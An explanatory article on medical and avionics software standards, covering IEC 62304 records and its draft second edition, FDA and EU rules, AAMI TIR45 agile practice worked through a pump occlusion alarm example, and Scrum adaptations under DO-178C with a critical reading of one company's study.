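Manufacturers rarely write all of their software themselves. IEC 62304 uses the term SOUP (software of unknown provenance) for ready-made software not developed for medical devices, and for older software without adequate development records. A commercial operating system in the pump would be SOUP. Under the 2015 amendment, a manufacturer can't claim that an entire medical device software system is SOUP.

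According to the usual account of IEC 62304, whose text is paywalled, the manufacturer must record each SOUP item's name, maker and exact version. For classes B and C, it must also specify what the item needs to do and what hardware and software it depends on, and check the supplier's published list of defects for any that could contribute to a hazardous situation. The maintenance plan must cover updates, patches and the end of the supplier's support.

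The manufacturer doesn't have to reconstruct how the supplier developed the operating system. But if the supplier lists a defect that can make timers drift after 50 days of continuous running, the manufacturer must decide whether this could delay the pump's alarm.

Clause 8 requires an approved change request for any change to an item under version control. The team then makes the change, repeats any earlier work it invalidated, and verifies the result. The records must link the change to its request, its approval and any problem report that prompted it.

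Clause 9 covers problem reports. Its tasks, as listed in the IEC table of contents, include investigating the problem, telling the people affected, looking for trends across reports, and verifying the fix. Clause 6, on maintenance, also sets requirements for problem reports, and the Johner Institute says many manufacturers don't understand why both clauses do.

Suppose nurses complain that the pump's alarm goes off whenever a patient bends an arm, and the team proposes raising the pressure limit by half. The line would then have to stretch further before the alarm sounds. If it took in 0.5 ml before the pressure reached the old limit, it would take in roughly 0.75 ml before the new one. The delay is that volume divided by the flow rate:

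| Flow rate | Delay with old limit | Delay with new limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ml per hour | 30 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 1 ml per hour | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

The change is harmless for a patient receiving fluids at 60 ml per hour, but a patient on concentrated noradrenaline at 1 ml per hour could go without the drug for an extra quarter of an hour. The surge when the line clears would also be larger. Clause 7.4 requires the team to check changes for new risks of this kind. Retesting only whether the alarm sounds at the new limit would miss the problem.

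### The law in the United States and Europe

American and European regulators both require more of device makers than IEC 62304 does. In the United States, the older rules, known as design controls, were in section 820.30 of the FDA's 1996 quality regulation. The FDA finalised their replacement, the Quality Management System Regulation, in February 2024, and it took effect on 2 February 2026.

Design and development duties now come from section 820.10(c) of the new regulation and Clause 7 of ISO 13485, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* page. References to the "design history file", a company's record of a design, now point to design and development files, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Issues Technical Amendments to Align Device Regulations With the New QMSR*. The FDA also stopped using the inspection technique that had structured its factory visits for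 decades, according to King & Spalding's law firm alert *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026).

*FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024), by the law firm Jones Day, concludes that the rule doesn't fundamentally change what an effective quality system requires. Risk management has become more prominent, though. An FDA spokesperson told RAPS, for its article *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2 year transition*, that the old regulation explicitly addressed risk management in one subsection, while ISO 13485 addresses it throughout.

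Three terms from design controls remain in everyday use:

- **Design input** is the set of requirements that a design must satisfy, such as the pump's pressure limit and the one-second rule for a silent sensor.
- **Design output** is the result of the design work, such as the architecture and the code. It has to be in a form that somebody can check against the inputs.
- **Design review** is a planned, documented examination of the design at a suitable stage. The reviewers ask whether the requirements are adequate and whether the design can meet them.

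A document can be both an input and an output. The architecture, for example, is an output for the people who wrote it and an input for the programmer. Checking the code against the pressure limit is only verification, so it can't show whether a 45-minute delay is acceptable for the patient.

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. EN 62304 no longer gives a legal presumption of conformity, but the Johner Institute still regards the 2015 text as the state of the art. A manufacturer can use another method, but must convince its notified body, the organisation that assesses devices before they go on sale.

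European law also sorts devices into risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), which determine how closely outsiders examine the product. These are separate from the software safety classes, which determine the IEC 62304 tasks the manufacturer must perform.

### Where the second edition stands

A published second edition still looks years away. A first attempt to revise the standard produced IEC's *Health software* (2019), a draft for voting, and ISO's *Health software* (2021), which went to a ballot in early 2021. That attempt was withdrawn around the turn of 2022.

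The committee began again and circulated a new draft in 2025, which drew nearly 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee would issue a second draft within weeks. The institute expected the final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, slightly later than IEC's forecast of October 2028. The institute's timeline is more credible than Critical Software's, which has the final-draft stage starting in May 2026, because a member of the drafting team gives an account similar to the institute's.

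That member is Christian Kaestner, who presented the draft with Lola Furlong of the software company Qualio. In their slides, *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, they say the work is just past the first committee draft and guess that the revision will be published in 2028. They stress that the presentation isn't official and that the wording may change.

Under the draft, software qualifies for the lower level if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. The assessment would still take external controls into account. A manufacturer would assume that the software contains defects but could give reasons why they are unlikely to cause a failure. Even the lower level would require architectural design, which class A does not currently require.

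Merging classes B and C may not simplify much in practice. The Johner Institute reports that members of the German committee are discussing whether a manufacturer could use its development plan to recreate the old distinction within the higher level.

### How it differs from DO-178C

IEC 62304 requires the team to verify that the architecture implements the requirements, but not to link each requirement to particular lines of code. DO-178C trace data, by contrast, extends to the source code. Papers on traceability often treat the two standards alike. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026), for example, lists both as requiring companies to trace every requirement to its implementation and verification, which overstates what IEC 62304 explicitly requires.

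In return, traces under IEC 62304 go back to the hazard, a link that DO-178C leaves to the aircraft's safety assessment. Someone reading the pump's records can see which hazard the one-second rule addresses without asking another department. However, code that no requirement calls for is harder to find than under DO-178C.

The standards also differ on independence. At level A, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to perform many of the checks. The current IEC 62304 has no comparable list of checks, so a programmer may verify their own class C unit unless company procedures forbid it. According to Kaestner and Furlong's slides, the draft second edition would make manufacturers document the degree of independence at both of its levels, but the slides don't mention a minimum.

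The old American design controls filled part of this gap. Section 820.30 required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485, which has replaced those controls in American law, calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but does not explicitly require such a reviewer.

Code coverage may be the largest difference between IEC 62304 and DO-178C. DO-178C prescribes how much of the code the tests must exercise, up to MC/DC at level A, while IEC 62304 sets no coverage figure even for class C. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria for its units, and class C adds topics to consider, such as fault handling and the initialisation of variables. Suppose a programmer adds code that makes a pump ignore sudden pressure spikes and tells nobody. Coverage analysis under DO-178C would probably expose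 it. A class C team that doesn't measure coverage could release the pump without ever running that code, although many teams measure coverage voluntarily.

### The records for the occlusion alarm

With the alarm in class C, the manufacturer would need at least these records:

| Record | What it contains for the alarm |
|---|---|
| Safety classification | Class C, the reasoning, and any external controls considered |
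| Development plan | Tasks, methods, tools and the way the team records trace links |
| Software requirements | The pressure limit, the response time and the one-second rule for a silent sensor |
| Architecture | The alarm component, its connections to the sensor and motor, and any separation from other code |
| Detailed design | How each unit reads, compares and reacts to the pressure |
| Code and unit verification | The approved version, the acceptance criteria and the results |
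| Integration and system tests | Procedures, results and defects found, including the unplugged-sensor test |
| SOUP records | The operating system's version, what the alarm needs from it, and a review of its known defects |
| Hazard trace | Links from the blocked line to each software cause, control and test |
| Design reviews | Who took part, what they decided and what remained open |
| Release record | The version, how the team built it, and an assessment of remaining defects |
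| Problem reports and changes | The nurses' complaint, the investigation, the decision and any retesting |

This list doesn't include evidence that the pressure limit suits a patient receiving 1 ml per hour. To show this, the manufacturer has to validate the whole pump, including through tests with nurses, who have to hear the tone on a noisy ward.

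## How AAMI TIR45 fits IEC 62304 into short iterations

AAMI TIR45 is a guide to building medical device software in short iterations while complying with IEC 62304 and the FDA's rules. Its basic method is to repeat most of the standard's activities for each small piece of the software. A team building the pump's blocked-line alarm would specify, design, code and test one piece of the alarm's behaviour in a few days, then do the same for the next.

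### What TIR45 is and what changed in 2023

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American body that brings together device makers and the FDA, first published TIR45 in 2012. "TIR" stands for technical information report, which carries less authority than a standard. According to its scope, the current edition, *Guidance on the use of AGILE practices* (2023), offers recommendations and is not intended to prescribe a method for a specific situation. A manufacturer still has to satisfy IEC 62304, but it can use TIR45 to explain to an auditor how its working methods do so.

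The FDA accepts agile development but doesn't appear to prefer it. In slides on its 2023 guidance for software submissions, the agency states that the guidance recommends no particular life cycle model, whether waterfall, spiral or agile. The 2018 reprint of TIR45 also came with a notice that the participation of federal staff does not amount to government endorsement. The software vendor Greenlight Guru, in *AAMI TIR45*, goes further than this evidence supports. It reports that the FDA recognises TIR45 as a consensus standard, and argues that the agency wouldn't have done so if it didn't want people to use agile methods.

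TIR45's advice comes from experience inside companies. Manufacturers and regulators had been asking which agile practices suit medical software, and AAMI judged that enough manufacturers had tried them for it to offer some answers. One of the principal authors, Kelly Weyrauch, had led the move to agile methods at the device maker Medtronic, according to *Kelly Weyrauch*, a profile by the systems engineering society INCOSE.

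The second edition has 105 pages, up from 74 in the 2012 edition. The Johner Institute describes the changes as "not revolutionary". AAMI reorganised some content, updated the references and added chapters on agile practices. AAMI's course description, *Key Updates*, lists new advice on digital documentation, on approvals and signatures, and on fitting cybersecurity, risk management, design validation and usability work into iterations.

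Part of the new edition of TIR45, which AAMI published in March 2023, is already out of date. It covers the FDA's 2005 guidance on software submissions, which the FDA replaced three months later, and the FDA's design controls, which the agency has since replaced with ISO 13485. TIR45 already addresses ISO 13485, so its advice probably still applies, but a company that copied section numbers from TIR45 into its procedures will have to correct them.

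AAMI says a team using this approach must work within an established quality management system, define its life cycle model, and show how that model satisfies the regulations. The team also needs strong change management, because a team that can change its software quickly will be tempted to skip the checks. The documentation must serve the developers as well as the regulators.

### Four layers

AAMI TIR45 divides the work into four nested layers. A project contains releases, a release contains increments, and an increment contains stories. TIR45 uses "increment" for both the iteration and its result.

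AAMI charges for TIR45, so the public accounts of the layers are second-hand. Besides the Johner Institute's summary, a detailed one comes from Alarcón Roldán (2015), in *Establishing Guidelines for Medical Device Software Development Using Agile*, a master's thesis. It uses the 2012 edition to propose a development process for a start-up's baby monitor, which sounds an alarm when an infant stops breathing. The two accounts give slightly different lengths:

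| Layer | Result | Length, per Johner Institute | Length in Alarcón Roldán's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The finished device | Months, a year or longer | The product's whole lifetime |
| Release | A finished device or a version for internal testing | One to several months | Three to six months |
| Increment | A set of functions, not necessarily the complete software | One to four weeks | Two to four weeks |
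| Story | One function or part of one | One to a few days | One to three days |

The next table, based on Alarcón Roldán's description, shows where each IEC 62304 activity takes place. The Johner Institute's summary outlines the same pattern.

| IEC 62304 activity | Project | Release | Increment | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5.2 Requirements | High-level | No | No | Detailed |
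| 5.3 Architecture | Coarse | No | No | Detailed |
| 5.4 Detailed design | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5.5 Implementation | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5.6 Integration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5.7 System testing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5.8 Release | No | Yes | No | No |

Planning happens at every layer and gets more detailed from project to story. At the project layer, managers set the scope, form the team and divide the work into releases. For each release, they decide when the team must integrate the software with the rest of the device, such as the pump's motor. For each increment, the team chooses and schedules stories, and for each story it assigns tasks to people.

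At the project layer, the team turns what it knows into a prioritised backlog of high-level requirements. It adds the details only when it takes up a story. The team also outlines the architecture early and refines it story by story. Alarcón Roldán suggests either spending the whole first iteration on the outline or setting aside small architecture tasks that belong to no story.

He also has the detailed design emerge as the programmers write the code. A class C team must document its detailed design, and if it writes the document after the code, a reviewer learns only what the programmer did, just as the oven's two-second requirement only described the door code. His proposal reduces this risk by having programmers write unit tests alongside the code. If they write each test first, from the story's acceptance criteria, they can't copy the code's behavior into it.

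System testing spreads over three layers because testers can't always run a test on the day they write it. They write the test when the team defines the requirement, but may run it weeks later, once the other parts it depends on exist. At the release layer, the team reruns the existing tests on the assembled software.

### Many pairs instead of one big set

In a waterfall project, the team approves a large set of design inputs before it starts designing. In TIR45, the team instead produces design inputs and outputs in small pairs, one for each story, throughout the project. An output from one story can change the input to another.

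The input is the user story with its acceptance criteria, the conditions the result must meet. AAMI wants these to include non-functional aspects, such as an alarm's volume or response time. The Johner Institute infers that everything else the team produces for the story must then count as output, including the architecture, design, code, test specifications and test results.

The definition of done ensures that each story's code and records are complete. For the pump, it might require a reviewed requirement linked to its hazard and its tests, an updated design, passing tests, and another review of the hazard analysis. The product owner, who manages the backlog, accepts the story only if it meets every condition. Otherwise the story returns to the backlog, so the team can't report progress on code whose records are missing.

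Teams that leave out these conditions tend to run into problems later. Kaestner's *Agile medical device software development* describes a common mistake in which developers work in iterations while the company still oversees them in phases. Documentation and risk assessments then pile up at the end and lead to rework.

A demonstration at the end of an iteration is a natural time for a design review, but the review doesn't have to be formal. AAMI recommends that the manufacturer's software development plan specify which reviews at the end of increments and releases count as formal design reviews. In a question-and-answer exchange in *Agile for Medical Devices*, the consultants Shoemaker and Van Schooenderwoert (2012) say that neither IEC 62304 nor the FDA requires a formal sign-off at each iteration. On their reading, one documented review before release is enough if it covers requirements,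 design and testing.

AAMI TIR45 recommends a documented sign-off when the team accepts features, singly or in groups. The sign-off can be brief if the people signing helped set the acceptance criteria and saw the feature working. An approver who sees forty stories for the first time on the last day can do little more than trust the team.

Auditors also expect large documents, such as the software requirements specification. AAMI advises teams to define how they write, control and approve documentation "as a sum of its parts". The team approves each requirement with its story, and the specification consists of all the approved requirements, so at release the approver only has to check that the set is complete and consistent.

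### The pump alarm through one release

Suppose the pump's software team plans to include the alarm in a twelve-week release of six two-week iterations. At the project layer, the team has written two high-level requirements: the pump must stop when the line is blocked, and the nurse must hear a warning whenever the pump automatically stops delivering the drug.

The team has also sketched the architecture. A driver passes readings from the pressure sensor to the alarm component, which can stop the motor and signal a separate tone component to sound the loudspeaker. The low-battery warning uses the same tone component. Settling this early matters because the pump has only one loudspeaker, which several stories will need.

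The first three stories are:

| Story | Acceptance criteria |
|---|---|
| 1. As a nurse, I want a warning when the line is blocked so that I can clear it. | The motor stops and the tone sounds within half a second of the pressure passing the limit. The tone reaches 60 decibels at three metres. |
| 2. As a nurse, I want to mute the tone so that I can concentrate on clearing the line. | One press mutes the tone for two minutes. The red light stays on. The tone returns if the line is still blocked. |
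| 3. As a nurse, I want a warning when the pressure sensor fails so that I know the pump can't detect a blockage. | The motor stops and the tone sounds if no new reading arrives for one second. |

In the first iteration, the team outlines the architecture and completes the first two stories. The final loudspeaker won't arrive until week eight, so a tester writes the loudness test now and the team records it as outstanding, to run at the release layer.

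In the second iteration, the team builds story 3. The tester unplugs the sensor, the motor stops, and the tone sounds. Then she tries something a nurse might do. She blocks the line, mutes the tone, clears the line and restarts the pump 30 seconds after muting. Ten seconds later she unplugs the sensor. The pump stops at 41 seconds, as it should, but no tone sounds because the mute still has 79 seconds to run.

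Every story meets its acceptance criteria, and none of the criteria is faulty, but the pump violates the second high-level requirement. A patient on noradrenaline would go without the drug for more than a minute with only a red light as a warning, and the nurse may have turned to another bed. The programmer of story 2 made the mute block every tone, which was reasonable when only one alarm existed.

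The team now has to add a requirement that a new alarm condition must end the mute at once. Because the product owner has already accepted the mute, this changes an approved requirement, so the team has to raise a change request. The team adds the cause "mute still active when a second fault occurs" to the hazard analysis and links it to the requirement and its test. The change goes near the top of the backlog as story 4, and the team builds it in the third iteration. It reruns the tests for the first three stories and checks the low-battery warning, which shares the tone component.

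Shoemaker and Van Schooenderwoert say this kind of loop, in which features create hazards and the controls for those hazards are new features, occurs in any life cycle. They argue that iterations give the team repeated chances to re-examine the hazards, and they advise looking a few iterations ahead. A team that had discussed stories 2 and 3 together might have found the problem before writing any code.

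In week twelve, the team runs every system test on the version it intends to release, including the outstanding loudness test. It lists the remaining defects, and the formal design review takes place. The consolidated requirements for the alarm look like this:

| Requirement at release | Stories | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| When the pressure passes the limit, the software stops the motor and sounds the tone within half a second. The tone reaches 60 decibels at three metres. | 1 | Blocked line; loudness |
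| One press mutes the tone for two minutes or until a new alarm condition begins. The red light stays on. The tone returns if the fault remains. | 2, changed by 4 | Mute; second fault during mute |
| If no new reading arrives for one second, the software stops the motor and sounds the tone. | 3 | Unplugged sensor |

The release has four stories but only three requirements, because story 4 changed a requirement that already existed.

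### The Johner Institute's criticisms

The Johner Institute supports agile development for medical devices. It says fixed-length iterations and automated tests improve software, and it endorses AAMI's advice to settle the architecture early. It also has several complaints about how TIR45 works in practice, which come from its consulting projects, but it doesn't report how often each problem occurs. The pump's release offers a way to check whether the complaints are at least plausible.

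Under TIR45, the team writes high-level requirements for the whole project and detailed ones for each story, with no level in between. The institute says that breaking down both requirements and architecture in one step often causes problems, and that the team should also refine both at the release layer.

The pump example supports this complaint. "The nurse must hear a warning" is too broad to expose the mute problem, and each story is too narrow. A one-page list of every alarm in the release, with a note on how muting affects each, would probably have exposed it on the first day. AAMI has teams plan at the release layer, but choosing which stories to build doesn't show how they interact. Because TIR45 isn't prescriptive, a manufacturer can add release-level requirements without departing from it, and probably should for class C software.

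The same gap makes it easy to mishandle changes that affect the whole system. According to the institute, companies often have no clear rules for approving such changes when they arise within a story, or don't follow the rules they have. It also says teams update their plans more carelessly the closer they get to the story layer. In the pump example, somebody had to remember that the low-battery warning uses the tone component. The coarse architecture shows this connection, but that helps only if the programmer checks it before changing the mute.

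The institute reports that many manufacturers struggle when an auditor or inspector asks to see all the software requirements together. It considers the advice about the sum of the parts helpful only under certain conditions.

Whether this works seems to depend on what the parts are. User stories don't add up to a correct set of requirements, because a story records a change the team wanted, not how the software must behave now. For example, story 2 lets the nurse silence the alarm for two minutes, and story 4 adds an exception. An auditor can reconcile two stories, but after five years of releases there may be hundreds, many of them amending one another. The approach works if each story updates a separate set of current requirements and the definition of done includes that update.

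American manufacturers need that set anyway, because the FDA recommends including a software requirements specification in a submission. They also need a frozen copy for every release, because an investigator can't use a database of only current requirements to find out what a pump sold six years ago had to do. The institute points out that manufacturers must keep consistent technical documentation for more than ten years for products on the market, which can be harder with agile methods.

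If the team waits until it starts a story to write detailed requirements, the developers may end up writing them. The institute says this happens especially with software that is part of a physical device. Usability specialists and requirements engineers then have too little say, which leads to poor user interfaces and unnecessary iterations.

A programmer could have chosen the pump's two-minute mute without knowing how long nurses take to clear a line. Kaestner would address this by involving people from outside the development team early, with quality and regulatory staff adding their own items to the backlog and helping plan each iteration. The definition of "stakeholder" that he quotes from TIR45 includes subject matter experts and customers, but it doesn't name usability specialists. Shoemaker and Van Schooenderwoert want stakeholders to agree before an iteration on what will prove that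 each feature works. A company could apply this by requiring a usability specialist to approve the acceptance criteria for any story with a user interface before it enters an iteration.

Such a rule settles who decides, but timing remains a problem for software inside a device. Suppose nurses turn out to need one button to mute the tone and another to pause the pump. If the factory has already ordered the moulds for a front panel with one button, the software team has learned this too late, however quickly it can change the code. The software team therefore has to work out the details of anything that depends on the hardware before the hardware team commits to a design, which may be months before the iteration that implements the story.

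The institute has repeatedly warned manufacturers against using agile development to discover stakeholder requirements by trial and error. It notes that AAMI's list of the advantages of agile methods doesn't include adapting to constantly changing customer requirements.

That is true of the advantages, but adapting to change appears elsewhere in TIR45. Alarcón Roldán's list of principles from the 2012 edition includes accepting that customer needs will probably change during the project and accommodating those changes efficiently. He also bases his process on an evolutionary life cycle, which assumes that nobody fully understands the users' needs at the start. He expects demonstrations after each iteration to reveal wrong requirements early.

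Both positions have merit, and the disagreement is mostly about which questions need working software. A researcher can learn how long nurses take to clear a line by spending a few shifts on a ward. Finding out by shipping successive versions to test users would mean repeating the change request, the hazard review and the tests each time the number changed, which is a lot of work for class C software. By contrast, nurses could hardly have reported the clash between the mute and the failed sensor in an interview, because they had never used this pump. The tester found it within minutes once both features were running.

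## Agile development under DO-178C and other safety standards

Avionics teams have less guidance than medical device makers on building in short iterations. The closest thing they have to TIR45 is probably the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1050 Agile Methodology* (2024), an eight-page paper from a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE. The paper isn't official guidance and doesn't explain how to implement agile methods, so companies and researchers have had to work out the details. Most have adapted Scrum, a popular agile method that calls its iterations sprints and gives each team a coach, the Scrum Master.

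### When work starts to count

A team can begin informally by writing rough requirements, building something, trying it out and revising the requirements as it learns. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, DO-178C allows this as long as the team doesn't claim certification credit for the work by offering it to the authority as evidence. Before a review or test can count for credit, the team has to baseline the items being checked. Formal change control and problem reporting apply from then on.

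For the overspeed warning, the designer could spend a sprint replaying recorded speed data through filters that wait for two, three or four high readings. The team could drop any of these filters without a change request. Once the team baselines the three-reading rule and tests the code against it, switching to two readings requires an impact assessment. So does any change by the aircraft maker to the 500 ms limit.

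The team decides when to start the formal process, and the timing is hard to get right. If it baselines too early, every experiment needs paperwork. If it waits too long, it has to repeat reviews and tests on a large body of software, and people may have forgotten details needed for the formal records, such as the reason for a derived requirement.

Backlogs can also cause trouble, because agile teams usually mix new features and corrections in one list. The Forum warns that some of these items qualify as problem reports under DO-178C and that the team must manage them as such. Any that remain open at the end belong in the Software Accomplishment Summary. A product owner on an ordinary project can defer a minor defect for a year without telling anyone, but an avionics company that did the same would be keeping a known defect from the certification authority.

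### How one company changed Scrum

Umer gives the most detailed account of an adaptation, in a study of a company that maintains Level A flight control software. The company had used the V-model for two decades and released a new version about once a year. Some features were no longer useful by the time pilots received them. In its first Scrum project, the company built autopilot modes such as Altitude Hold, which keeps the aircraft at a chosen height.

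Scrum normally has one product owner, but this project had three: a systems engineer from the company, another from the aircraft manufacturer's side, and a pilot. To support the change, Umer cites, among other research, a post-mortem of aerospace projects in which product owners often overlooked technical details, and four case studies in another organisation that had come to depend too heavily on a single owner. The three owners' priorities can differ. A pilot might ask for Altitude Hold first because it matters most in flight, while the aircraft engineer might prefer the cockpit interface because it would allow early tests with the other systems on board.

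The team wrote 80 user stories, which served as the high-level requirements. Each was reviewed before the team could select it. Six of the stories covered certification work, such as maintaining trace links and preparing for audits, so the team had to plan and estimate that work alongside the autopilot functions.

Each story had to pass two sets of acceptance criteria. The product owners checked the functional ones, such as that Altitude Hold engages only if sensor inputs are valid and no critical fault is active. A certification sub-team checked compliance, including whether somebody had reviewed and approved the derived requirements and whether there was evidence for every Level A objective.

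The team at Umer's company had 28 members, although Scrum recommends ten or fewer. Agile methods favour small teams whose members share the work, while safety-critical projects need specialists. *A Systematic Literature Review on Application of Agile Software Development Process Models* (Maqsood, 2025) treats how to organise such teams as an open question. Umer's company split its team into seven sub-teams that shared a backlog and met daily. Testers were separate from programmers, but programmers reviewed one another's low-level requirements and code, which DO-178C's rule on independence allows.

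A documentation sub-team maintained the trace matrices and wrote the certification documents so that programmers could concentrate on the software. This seems to have a drawback, because the programmer usually knows why a low-level requirement satisfies a high-level one, but someone else records the link. Verocel's auditors asked for explanations of just this kind of link. Umer did not measure whether the links were correct.

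Umer breaks the story for engaging Altitude Hold into 22 tasks, only five of which are for writing the flight code. The others include design, reviews, simulation software, MC/DC tests, trace updates and quality audits. The company chose four-week sprints over two-week ones because a story wasn't done until the team had finished all of its tasks.

The company also briefed the certification authority before development began. The authority accepted the plan but raised its level of involvement from medium to high, so the company had four on-site reviews instead of the usual one, plus three document reviews. The two sides agreed to hold the development and verification reviews after about half of the sprints.

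### Verification at the end

The company tried to complete verification within each sprint and kept the final month for audits and release. Scrum4DO178C, another adaptation, adds a last round of verification for the whole release. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva, 2025) describes four stages: specification, implementation, software testing, and integration with the hardware. Each small group of functions goes through all four, which turns one large V-model into a series of "micro-Vs". A "hardening" step then checks the release again.

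In the implementation stage, a developer writes the low-level requirements in a file next to the code and submits them for review through a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the shared project. After the requirements pass, programmers write the code and submit it through a second pull request. This order avoids the problem in the oven door example, where a requirement was copied from the code.

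Ribeiro and colleagues also built tools around these pull requests. One copies new requirements into the requirements database, records who changed which file, and updates the trace matrices. Another assembles a package of evidence at the end of a sprint or release. People still write the requirements and the design, and they check that each package is complete. The tools produce only two of the documents that certification requires, but they could still save a good deal of work, because engineers have long compiled trace matrices by hand, often at the end of a project.

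### What Umer measured

Umer compared the autopilot project with a waterfall project at the same company that built a function to help the aircraft avoid hitting the ground. Both projects developed Level A software for the same aircraft. The hours came from the company's time-tracking system, which records time for both people and machines.

| Measure | Scrum | Waterfall | Scrum's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
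| Duration | 7 months | nearly 9 months | |
| Team | 28 people | 25 people | |
| System requirements | 18 | 12 | |
| Functional high-level requirements | 74 | 22 | |
| Total effort per high-level requirement | 17 hours | 72 hours | 76% lower |
| Verification and validation effort per high-level requirement | 7 hours | 28 hours | 75% lower |
| Defects per high-level requirement | 0.25 | 0.55 | 55% lower |
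| Average time from introducing a defect to finding it | 6 days | 24 days | 75% lower |
| Average time from finding a defect to resolving it | 4 days | 18 days | 78% lower |
| Share of effort spent on rework | 13% | 22% | |
| Defects found after release | 0 | 2 | |
| Requirement changes accepted | 5 | 0 | |

Three of the main results depend on how finely each team divided its requirements. The Scrum team wrote about four high-level requirements for each system requirement, while the waterfall team wrote fewer than two. Splitting every requirement in two would halve the hours and defects per requirement, even if nobody worked any faster. Umer acknowledges that this difference may explain part of the gains.

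Multiplying the averages by the number of requirements gives rough totals:

| | Scrum | Waterfall | Scrum's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1,258 hours | 1,584 hours | 21% lower |
| Verification and validation effort | 518 hours | 616 hours | 16% lower |
| Defects found before release | about 18 | about 12 | about 50% higher |
| Effort per system requirement | 70 hours | 132 hours | 47% lower |
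| Defects per system requirement | about 1 | about 1 | none |

System requirements are probably a fairer unit of comparison, because they came from the aircraft's engineers rather than the teams being compared. Umer describes them as comparable in scope and effort across the two projects, but this unit is also imperfect because some of the autopilot requirements applied to other systems on the aircraft. Per system requirement, the Scrum team used about half as much effort as the waterfall team, but its software had as many defects.

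The reported hours look too low. For a team of 28, 1,258 hours is about 45 hours each over seven months. The waterfall team's total is about 63 hours each over nearly nine months. At the average of 17 hours per story, a story with 22 tasks, like Altitude Hold, would get about three-quarters of an hour per task. These low figures are hard to explain because Umer defines the measure as total project effort. Perhaps most people spent most of their time on other projects, or perhaps the figures leave out some kinds of work. Any missing hours could change the comparison in either direction.

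The detection and resolution times are more convincing because they don't depend on the number of requirements. Somebody had to estimate when each defect entered the software, but the improvement is plausible. A team that tests code in the month it writes it will find most coding errors within weeks, and programmers can fix an error more easily while they still remember the code.

Even so, Umer compared only two projects, both in one company that Umer could not name. Nobody assigned the methods at random, and an autopilot and a ground-collision function may differ in difficulty. Unlike the waterfall team, the Scrum team also had a pilot, an aircraft systems and safety engineer, and a Scrum expert. A pilot might well have shortened the waterfall project too, since Umer attributes part of its delay to slow agreement on requirements.

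Umer's study is better evidence that the approach is feasible than that it is efficient. A Level A team built its certification evidence sprint by sprint, went through reviews by an authority that knew about the method, and delivered software in what Umer calls a certifiable state. I put much less weight on the 76% figure.

### The cost of checking again

The extra work seems to have gone into repeated verification. In a survey of all team members after the project, 70% said Scrum made them redo work such as MC/DC analysis and regression tests (reruns of earlier tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything). For Level A, the company must show coverage on the final, complete program, so coverage from the second sprint is out of date once the third sprint changes the code.

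Retesting adds up quickly over several sprints. Suppose a team finishes 15 stories in each of five sprints and reruns every story's tests each time. It tests 15 stories in the first sprint, 30 in the second, and 75 in the last, or 225 in total. A waterfall team that tested each story once would test 75. The difference can be smaller in practice, because waterfall teams also repeat tests after fixing defects, and an agile team can use its trace links to rerun only the tests that a change affects.

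Verification and validation took about 41% of the recorded effort in the Scrum project and 39% in the waterfall one, so repeating this work didn't appear to overwhelm the team. Automation probably helped, since the company already had qualified tools for coverage analysis. Machines can rerun tests overnight, but people still have to examine failures, review changed test cases and update the documents.

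Refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, was the next most common complaint, at 65%. Agile teams normally refactor all the time. Under DO-178C, the team has to put each such change through change control and impact analysis, then update the design, trace links and tests, which gives programmers a good reason to leave clumsy code alone.

In the same survey, 60% of respondents suggested reserving a final sprint for tidying the code and its comments. Editing comments doesn't normally alter the program that runs on the aircraft, but restructuring the code just before release would invalidate some of the evidence the team had just collected, which could be expensive to replace.

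### Results from other teams and standards

Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar (2025), in *Scrum4DO178C*, present a case study of their process, also at Level A. Umer reports that it made requirement changes easier to handle and development more efficient. In one place Umer says the process reduced verification and validation overhead, but in another lists increased verification overhead among its acknowledged challenges. Both could be true if the team repeated more checks but did less rework at the end. The four case studies that found too much dependence on one product owner also found duplicated verification, so the repetition is probably not unique to Umer's company.

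SafeScrum, developed by Hanssen, Stålhane and Myklebust, adapts Scrum to IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control and protection systems. It keeps safety requirements in a separate backlog from functional ones because the two change at different rates. According to Umer's summary, a two-year case study on a fire detection system validated the method and showed that the Scrum team needed an internal quality assurance role.

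That finding is hard to reconcile with aviation practice. The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that the roles of embedded quality assurance staff may overlap with those of testers and developers, whereas DO-178C requires separate responsibilities. A company can probably satisfy both by having the quality specialist attend the team's meetings but report to someone else. Umer's company did something similar, with a quality sub-team that took part in the project and audited the others' work.

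Before these studies, *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues, 2018) mapped 34 papers that drew on practical experience. It found more agreement about practices than about results. Eighteen papers recommended acceptance and unit testing, and eleven recommended frequent builds, but no more than five supported any single benefit, such as lower cost or better quality. The most common challenges, each reported in nine papers, were the heavy focus on documentation and the difficulty of planning up front. The earliest papers were very positive, and later ones discussed more and more difficulties.

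These counts show which topics researchers wrote about, not how often the practices worked. At a workshop held for the same study, representatives of six large Swedish companies had high hopes for hardening sprints. They also complained of having so many layers of requirements that they couldn't keep the safety requirements current.

Railway rules cover iterative development more explicitly than avionics rules do. Myklebust and other researchers applied agile methods under the older software standard, EN 50128, by incrementally building the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. EN 50716 replaced that standard in 2023. Secondary accounts of its paid text generally say that it describes iterative life cycles as well as linear ones, so railway teams don't have to argue, as avionics teams do, that iteration is allowed because the standard doesn't forbid it. A team should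 check the wording of EN 50716 before citing it in a plan.

### What the adaptations share

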